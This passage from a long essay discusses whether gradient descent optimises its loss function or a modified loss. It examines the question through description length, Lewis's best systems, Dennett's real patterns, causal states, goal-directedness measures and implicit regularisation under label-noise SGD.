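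Using SGD or momentum doesn't change the outcome much. An SGD run also depends on its batches, but a pseudo-random number generator can reproduce them from a short seed. For momentum, plain gradient-descent steps on Cattaneo and Shigida's modified loss exactly fit runs on the invariant surface, but that loss has no closed formula. The description "steps on L with momentum 0.9" is much shorter and also fits runs that start away from the surface.

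*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* studies how the shortest possible total description depends on a limit on the model's length. For a training run, the total length drops sharply once the limit is large enough for the model to include L, h and the update rule. Raising the limit further does not shorten the description.

A modified loss can therefore offer the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity only if we exclude discrete steps in advance. Flows are convenient for theory, but that doesn't make them fit the run better or describe it more briefly. Counting computing time as well as bits would not favour the modified loss either, because simulating a flow accurately usually takes many gradient evaluations per training step.

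### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the most general measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and someone could design a language in which a favourite hypothesis is the single symbol 0.

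For a truncated flow, the constant difference in description length between languages matters less as the run gets longer. If corrections take 12.5 bits per step, then after enough steps the flow has a longer description than the update rule in every language. The constant still matters when two candidates fit exactly, because neither needs corrections. Discrete steps on ½θ² and flow on 0.693θ² both predict the parabola run perfectly, so a language built around flows could make the second description shorter.

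Changing the variables can have a similar effect. In Koenigs's coordinate u from an earlier section, the exact flow near a minimum is du/dt = −au, whose only parameter is a. In θ, the same flow generally needs an infinite series. But someone starting from θ would have to describe u before using the simpler form.

In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, a chapter on inductive reasoning, Norton concludes that preferring short descriptions leads to the truth only if the language already suits the facts. His example is general relativity, which was notorious for its difficulty after the eclipse tests of 1919. By the 1970s, a standard textbook called its geometric foundation the simplest and most elegant of any theory, and described Newton's as complicated. Physicists had by then adopted a geometric language that suited Einstein's theory.

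### Simplicity as protection against noise

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued for simplicity without relying on description length. They used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model fitted to noisy data also fits some of the noise, so it looks better on those data than it will on new data. Akaike showed that for a model with k adjustable parameters, this overestimate averages about k units of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives the data. Subtracting k corrects for it. A simpler model can then score better than one that fits the data more closely, because it is likely to predict new data better. An extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one unit, and this threshold follows from the goal of prediction.

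A full-batch gradient-descent run has no noise of this kind, apart from rounding. The coefficients of the modified loss, such as the ¼ in front of h|g|², come from algebra rather than fitting, so k is zero. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer fewer terms.

The argument does apply to an observer who has only a record of an SGD run and tries to estimate the drift from it. Suppose gradient flow on L omits a small drift whose size in each step is one-hundredth of the noise. Estimating its coefficient from n steps improves predictions, on average, only if n is above about 10,000. With fewer steps, sampling error in the estimate adds more prediction error than leaving the drift out. Someone with the training code can calculate the drift instead of estimating it.

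Norton points out that ordinary curve fitting assumes an exact curve and data with errors, and gives an example in which the data are exact and the formula is approximate. The fraction of whole numbers up to x that are prime is approximately 1/(log x − a). The best fit for x between 10 and 100 has a = 0.41, but for very large x the best value of a is close to 1. Fitting a flow to gradient-descent iterates also means fitting an approximate formula to exact data. The best choice of truncated modified loss similarly depends on the range of the data.

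### Lewis's best systems

The philosopher David Lewis explained what makes something a law of nature in terms of a balance between simplicity and strength. His account compares deductive systems whose theorems are all true. Strength is how much information a system gives about the world, and the laws are the general truths in the system with the best balance. A natural extension would be to treat the training objective as part of the best system for describing a training process.

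*Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (2025) reports that many critics complain that Lewis doesn't explain how to measure simplicity, how to weigh it against strength or what to do about ties. Lewis hoped these details wouldn't matter, because "if nature is kind then the best system will be robustly best".

For gradient descent, accuracy and simplicity hardly conflict, because the update rule is true, short and strong enough to give every iterate. Flow on the first modified loss predicts 0.535 when the next iterate is 0.5, so a system that includes this prediction has a false theorem and doesn't qualify for the comparison. We could weaken the prediction to "within 0.04 of 0.535", which is true, but the system would then be weaker than the update rule and still not obviously simpler.

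An exact modified loss is a closer rival to the update rule. Its flow gives the right values at whole steps, but it also gives positions between steps, which the training program doesn't have. If we restrict the flow to whole steps, it is exactly as strong as the update rule, so we have to choose between them on simplicity.

Wheeler (2016) notes that both simplicity and strength depend on the vocabulary, which is why many philosophers think Lewis's account needs a theory of "perfectly natural" properties to determine which vocabulary to use. Wheeler proposes measuring simplicity by compression instead, but changing the language can still change the compressed length by up to a constant.

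The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* also reports the objection that Lewis's account makes laws depend too much on us, because what counts as simple, strong or well balanced depends on our abilities, interests and purposes. *Towards a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* keeps the idea of a best system but argues that balancing simplicity against strength is the wrong standard. For training, a standard based on usefulness could favour different functions for different purposes. Someone studying the drift along a valley of minima might find the modified loss more useful, while someone writing a program to repeat the run would want L and the update rule.

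### A unique minimal predictor

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove a theorem that seems to offer what the criterion lacks, a single simplest description among those that predict best. They consider a process that produces a sequence of observations. Any way of sorting its possible pasts into groups gives a predictor that uses only the past's group to predict the future. They put two pasts in the same group, called a causal state, exactly when both give the same probabilities for every possible future.

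Knowing the causal state is as useful for prediction as knowing the entire past. No other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well uses less memory, where memory is the average number of bits needed to specify the current group. Any grouping that predicts equally well with the same memory is identical to the causal states, except possibly for pasts that have probability zero.

Once we know the current parameters θ in gradient descent, earlier iterates don't help predict later ones. If different values of θ also lead to different next iterates, the causal states are the values of θ, and the update map is the rule for moving between them.

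Settings with the same next iterate share a causal state. In Hofmann's example, the run that jumps from 1.158 to the minimum at 1 has the same future as a run already at 1, so the theorem assigns both points to the same causal state, even though L has different values at the two points.

Some algorithms need a state that includes more than θ. Momentum adds the velocity, and shuffled SGD adds the batches that remain in the epoch. When SGD samples batches with replacement, θ is enough, and the update rule gives probabilities for the next iterate.

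Unlike description length, the theorem's measure of simplicity counts only the memory needed to keep track of the state and ignores how complicated the transition rule is. This is partly why the theorem can guarantee a unique answer. But that answer is a set of states and a transition rule, not a loss. To get L from the update map, we still have to assume that the map takes a gradient step of size h, then solve for the gradient as before.

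Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the observations take discrete values and that the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time. The first assumption is not a serious problem, because computers store parameters to finite precision. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025), a more recent account, also allows the set of causal states to be finite, fractal or continuous. But a run isn't stationary while it is still improving. Once it has settled at its minimum, it is stationary, with one causal state and zero bits of memory. A run that alternates forever between two points has two states and needs one bit. We learn almost nothing about L in either case. The definition of a causal state still makes sense during training, but the proof that causal states use the least memory doesn't directly cover that stage.

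Shalizi's review of Dennett's *Brainchildren* in The Bactra Review discusses Quine's worry that several incompatible interpretations might fit the same behaviour equally well. In an addendum, Shalizi reports the uniqueness theorem but declines to say what it implies for either philosopher's view.

### Separating the goal from the procedure

Even if we know the update map perfectly, we can divide it into a function and a procedure in more than one way. From every θ, each of these pairs gives the same next iterate:

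- the function L, with a procedure that takes a step of size h downhill;
- the function −L, with a procedure that takes a step of size h uphill;
- the function 0, with a procedure that subtracts h g(θ) whatever function we give it;
- an exact modified loss, where one exists, with a procedure that follows its gradient flow for time h.

Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem for human behaviour. They split a person's policy, the rule by which the person chooses actions, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Biases and mistakes belong to the planner. They assume that an observer already knows the policy completely, so watching the person for longer can't help. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner turns it into exactly that policy.

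Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the strange pairs are very simple, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always follows the known policy. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. In any reasonable language, building these pairs from the policy takes little extra code, so their complexity is close to the minimum. For any pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) also produces the same behaviour, where −p reverses the sign of the reward it is given and then applies p. The two sign changes take little extra code, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person who wants R from one who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

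They also argue that the decomposition people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify each human bias in detail. For example, it would have to include the reason irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is less formal, and one could reply that the reasonable decomposition might still be the shortest way to generate the policy, even if it is long.

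The reply is stronger for training than for people. The third pair in the list above has a function of zero, but its procedure has to contain g, and the shortest way to specify g is usually to write down L and differentiate it, so the description is no shorter. The ordinary pair, L with downhill steps, therefore probably has the shortest description or close to it. However, −L with uphill steps is only a sign or two longer, and a language with "step uphill" as its basic instruction would reverse the order. Such a small difference in length is a poor reason to say that training reduces errors rather than increases them.

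We could recover L from the steps because we had already assumed that the procedure was gradient descent with step size h. Ramponi and colleagues similarly assumed that the agent was increasing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions about people normative, and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

Norton would look for the missing information in background facts. When we see a single line of bird tracks on a beach, we infer one bird rather than two one-legged birds hopping in step, and we might say that one bird is simpler. But if tracks cover the beach, we infer many birds, even though a single bird making them all would be simpler. What we know about birds supports both inferences, and "simpler" is shorthand for that knowledge.

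Suppose we find the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in a file. If a program produced them by repeatedly subtracting half the slope of ½θ², then ½θ² with discrete steps describes how they arose. But they could also be the positions of a bead that a spring pulls slowly through thick oil, photographed every half second. Then the right description is a flow on 0.693θ², in suitable units, and the bead does pass through the positions between photographs. The file is the same in both cases, so no rule for weighing accuracy against simplicity can be right about both. For a neural network, we know which kind of process produced the values because people wrote the training program.

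## Is the best-predicting function the objective, or only a good summary?

The modified loss may be a real feature of training even if we know that the program takes discrete steps on L, just as water is real even though it consists of molecules. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives the best-known defence of such higher-level descriptions. Because that defence rests on prediction, it is also a natural defence of the predictive-fit criterion.

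### Bars and gliders

Dennett approaches the question of whether beliefs are real through a simpler case. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars. Random errors then change some dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but we could instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the errors. With an efficient code, the list takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it takes all 900, so the rule saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody has found that description.

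How much error to accept for brevity depends on the purpose. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and is often wrong. Brown has found some order in Jones's errors and is wrong only 5% of the time, but must calculate much more for each bet. If both allow for their errors when choosing their odds, both get rich, and there may be no grounds to call one right and the other wrong.

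Flow on L counts as a real pattern by this test in the previous section's parabola run, because correcting its predictions took 16.8 bits per step, while writing out the iterates took 20. The flows with one, two and three corrections also pass. The test can therefore show that a function captures something about the run, but it can't select the single function that the predictive-fit criterion requires.

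Dennett also discusses rival accounts that predict about equally well. Suppose Jones and Brown each have an account of what Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but sometimes they predict different actions, even on very important matters, and each is right in some of those cases. Dennett holds that if neither can use these cases to improve their account, no deeper fact makes one account the true one.

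Exact fits are closer to Ella's case than the two second-order functions from an earlier section are. When several functions reproduce every step, their predictions of the iterates can't distinguish them. The second-order functions resemble her case in that each predicts gradient descent better in some regions, but we know why, and the update rule settles any disagreement about the next iterate.

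A system that follows a short exact rule, as gradient descent does, can still have rougher patterns that are useful for prediction. Dennett's example is John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. This short rule predicts everything on the grid, yet people who study the game also talk about gliders, groups of five cells that reappear one square further along a diagonal every four steps. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from gliders and similar parts, with perhaps 10¹³ cells. One could then predict its next move with far less computation by thinking about chess than by working out the cells.

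A short exact rule therefore doesn't make higher-level patterns unreal. But the chess description is useful because it saves so much calculation, whereas simulating flow on a modified loss usually takes more calculation than running the steps. To defend the modified loss in the same way, we need predictions that we can derive from it without a simulation.

### Infinitely many patterns

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that tests like this cannot separate real patterns from bogus ones. We can take any sequence of numbers of the same length as the data, call it the pattern, and call the rest of the data noise. Every dataset therefore contains every pattern, with more or less noise. Scientists already find several patterns in the same sea level measurements. They attribute a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator to the Earth's rotation, differences of about 150 metres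 between distant regions to its uneven gravity, and local differences of around 20 centimetres to factors such as tides and currents.

According to McAllister, testing patterns on new data doesn't show which ones are real. A pattern that fits the new data worse is still in them, with more noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. Looking for the shortest description doesn't show this either, because which description is shortest depends on what else affected the data. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

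We could describe the run 1, 0.5, 0.25 using flow on (θ − 3)² plus corrections. That flow moves away from zero and gives 1, 2.264, 2.729, but subtracting 1.764 from the second value and 2.479 from the third recovers the run. The parabola whose flow best compresses the run also changes with the step size h. It is 0.693θ² at h = 0.5 and 0.513θ² at h = 0.05, although the program computes the same L both times.

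The conclusion that all patterns are real is less convincing for training. McAllister argues that every component of the data must have some cause in the world. But we know that the causes of this run are L, h, the starting point and the update rule, and none of them has anything to do with (θ − 3)². McAllister deliberately excludes such background knowledge, because the aim is to find out from data what the world contains. Without that knowledge, the objection is strong, since a good fit alone can't show that a function plays any part in the process.

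James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test, which McAllister also rejects. Roughly, a pattern doesn't count as real if another real pattern gives the same predictions with less computation. The modified loss would probably fail this test, because the update rule gives the same predictions with less computation.

Tyler Millhouse treats the reality of patterns as a matter of degree, so that arbitrary patterns no longer count as much as any others. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute's example of a bogus pattern comes from researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective.

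In the parabola run, flow on 0.693θ² needs no interpretation, because its positions at whole steps are the iterates. Flow on (θ − 3)² needs a formula that turns each position p into ((3 − p)/2)^0.693. With that formula it gives the iterates 1, 0.5 and 0.25 exactly, so the bogus function's only disadvantage is that it needs one short extra formula.

An earlier paper by Millhouse, *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), adds a requirement that is more useful here. To interpret a physical system as a computer, we must also correctly predict what would happen if we intervened on it. Flow on 0.693θ² still predicts correctly if we move θ between steps, but not if we halve the step size. Gradient descent then takes θ from 1 to 0.75, while the flow takes it to 0.707 in the same time. Discrete steps on L still predict this correctly. A defender of the modified loss could reply that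 the real pattern is a family of functions, one for each step size h. That family meets the requirement, but we need L to write it down.

### Goals and mechanisms

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a score by comparing two kinds of description of a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description derives the system's actions from a function that the system optimises. The method starts with even odds between the two kinds and uses Bayes' rule to update them according to how probable each kind makes the observed behaviour. Within each kind, simpler descriptions can start with more weight.

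They borrow three examples from Dennett. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of a game-playing network such as AlphaGo's than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions.

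Orseau and colleagues tested the score on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. In another test, the triangle changed its destination partway. An agent with a fixed goal explained this about a trillion times worse than a device did, but an agent that could switch goals explained it about 700 trillion times better than a device. The result therefore depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the same point about behavioural measures in general, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that this score was tested only in small gridworlds.

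The device description of gradient descent is "subtract h g(θ)". For an agent description, L alone isn't enough. The agents in *Agents and Devices* usually choose the best available action, so if any move were allowed, an agent that wanted to minimise ½θ² would jump from 1 straight to 0. Gradient descent with h = 0.5 moves to 0.5. We can get the right step by giving the agent a different function to minimise when it chooses its next position y:

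g(θ)·(y − θ) + |y − θ|²/(2h).

The first term estimates the change in L from the slope at θ, and the second penalises moving away from θ. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives y = θ − h g(θ). Each step of gradient descent therefore minimises the sum of these terms exactly, but the sum accounts for only one step and uses only the local slope.

Both descriptions now predict every step perfectly, and both contain L and h. As with the thermostat, a longer run of gradient descent never gives evidence for one over the other. Flow on the first modified loss predicts the steps much less well. It needs 15.2 bits of correction per step, and each bit halves the probability it assigns to the data, so after ten steps that probability is 2¹⁵² times smaller than under either of the other two descriptions.

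*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes the question of which goal a system is optimising from the question of how far we can see it as optimising any goal. The predictive-fit criterion is an answer to the first question, and the agent–device score addresses the second. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which experiments can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be able to design new environments, and the agent must generalise perfectly and maximise its utility optimally. With gradient descent, we can see everything and start runs wherever we like, but the steps are not optimal for minimising L.

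### What "as though" promises

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with squared error and fresh random noise added to the labels at every step. They define a penalty R(θ) as the average, over the training examples, of the squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. They write that SGD "proceeds as though it is optimizing" the loss plus a multiple of R, but call this a "nonrigorous caricature" of their results.

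The theorem behind it is that a parameter setting with zero training error attracts nearby runs if and only if it is a local minimum of R among the settings with zero error. This doesn't single out R, because R² and e^R have the same minima. Anyone who says "as though" and means only the theorem is therefore making a claim about where training can settle, without committing to a particular function.

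The caricature also sets the penalty's strength to the step size times the standard deviation of the label noise. We can check this on the earlier two-parameter model, where R = x²(a² + b²). For a given product ab, R is smallest when a and b have the same size, which is where SGD with label noise ended up. As we saw, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4h²x²r², where r is now the error on the noisy label. Once the model fits, r² averages about s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. Flow on L + cR for time h multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − 4hcx², so the two match if c = hs², which is the step size times the variance of the noise, not its standard deviation.

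The penalty's strength is therefore the step size times the variance of the noise. The caricature is right only when s = 1. Doubling the noise makes the penalty four times as strong, whereas the caricature implies twice as strong.

In the same calculation, halving the step size h roughly quadruples the number of steps needed to halve a² − b². With x = 1 and s = 0.5, it takes about 7,000 steps at h = 0.01 and about 28,000 at h = 0.005. Blanc and colleagues likewise describe SGD as first reducing the training error nearly to zero, then moving slowly among the zero-error solutions towards smaller R. In one of their experiments, the time this slow movement took was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

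Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of L plus a penalty on sharp minima, whose weight depends on the step size, the noise and the batch size. Large step sizes also penalise large eigenvalues of the Hessian more than small ones. The theorem describes where SGD converges, but doesn't imply that SGD follows the gradient flow of the penalised loss to get there.

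These results provide what a defence like Dennett's needs, predictions that take little computation. In one experiment, Blanc and colleagues trained a model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Many matrices fit the measurements, but R favours those of low rank. Training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise, while error on new measurements fell to zero with the noise but stayed large without it. In another experiment, small ReLU networks learned a curve through 12 points. The curve depended on the random starting parameters when there was no label noise, but with noise, networks from ten starting points all learned simple curves, as the theory predicts.

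We can't predict from L which of these solutions training reaches, because they all have zero loss. We can find out by running the update rule, but we would have to run it again for each starting point. A description can help explain training even if simulating it takes a lot of compute. For example, Cohen and colleagues use their central flows to explain how adaptive optimisers, which adjust their own step sizes, move towards regions where they can take larger steps.

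### Three positions

Someone could say that L is the objective and everything else is numerical error. Every step uses the gradient of L, L stays the same when the step size changes, and the discrete steps determine L up to a constant. The weak part of this position is the word "error". The gap between the steps and the gradient flow is an error for a numerical analyst who wants to solve the flow equation, but people who train networks usually have no interest in the flow, and experiments by Smith and colleagues suggest that the gap can help them. A defender of L can accept this and call the gap a bias of the procedure, much as johnswentworth did.

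Others could say that the modified loss is the objective. It can differ between solutions with the same L, and training tends to move towards those where it is lower. Practitioners often try several step sizes and keep the one that gives the best test accuracy, so they may be choosing the strength of the penalty without knowing it. Anyone who holds this view has to specify which modified loss they mean, and often there is no exact one or more than one. Many runs also reduce the step size during training, which weakens the penalty, so the objective would keep changing. People sometimes change explicit penalties during training too, so a changing objective isn't absurd. But an objective that depends on the step size, the noise and the sampling method nearly describes the whole procedure.

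The third position is that once we know the update rule and what follows from it, there is no further fact about which function is the objective. Wallace (2024) takes a similar view of fluids in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. Physicists can derive a fluid's equations from the behaviour of its atoms, and Wallace argues that once we understand that derivation, no metaphysical question remains about how the two are related. A scientist who uses a pattern without calling it "real" does the same work as one who calls it real. Wallace still thinks fluids exist, because theories that include them explain and predict so much. Someone who holds the third position can likewise take modified losses seriously, including the theorems about where training settles.

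The comparison with fluids is imperfect, because the fluid and atomic descriptions apply at different scales, while L and the modified loss give different values to the same θ. They can also rank two settings in opposite orders. Consider the two-parameter model with x = 1, a target of 1, h = 0.01 and s = 0.5. Without the label noise, the loss is 0 at a = 5, b = 0.2, which fits the target exactly, and 0.01 at a = 1, b = 0.9. Adding hs²R changes these to about 0.063 and 0.015. On the third position, neither ranking is the true one. The ranking by L shows which setting fits the target better, and the ranking by the modified loss shows which one SGD is more likely to be near after a very long run.
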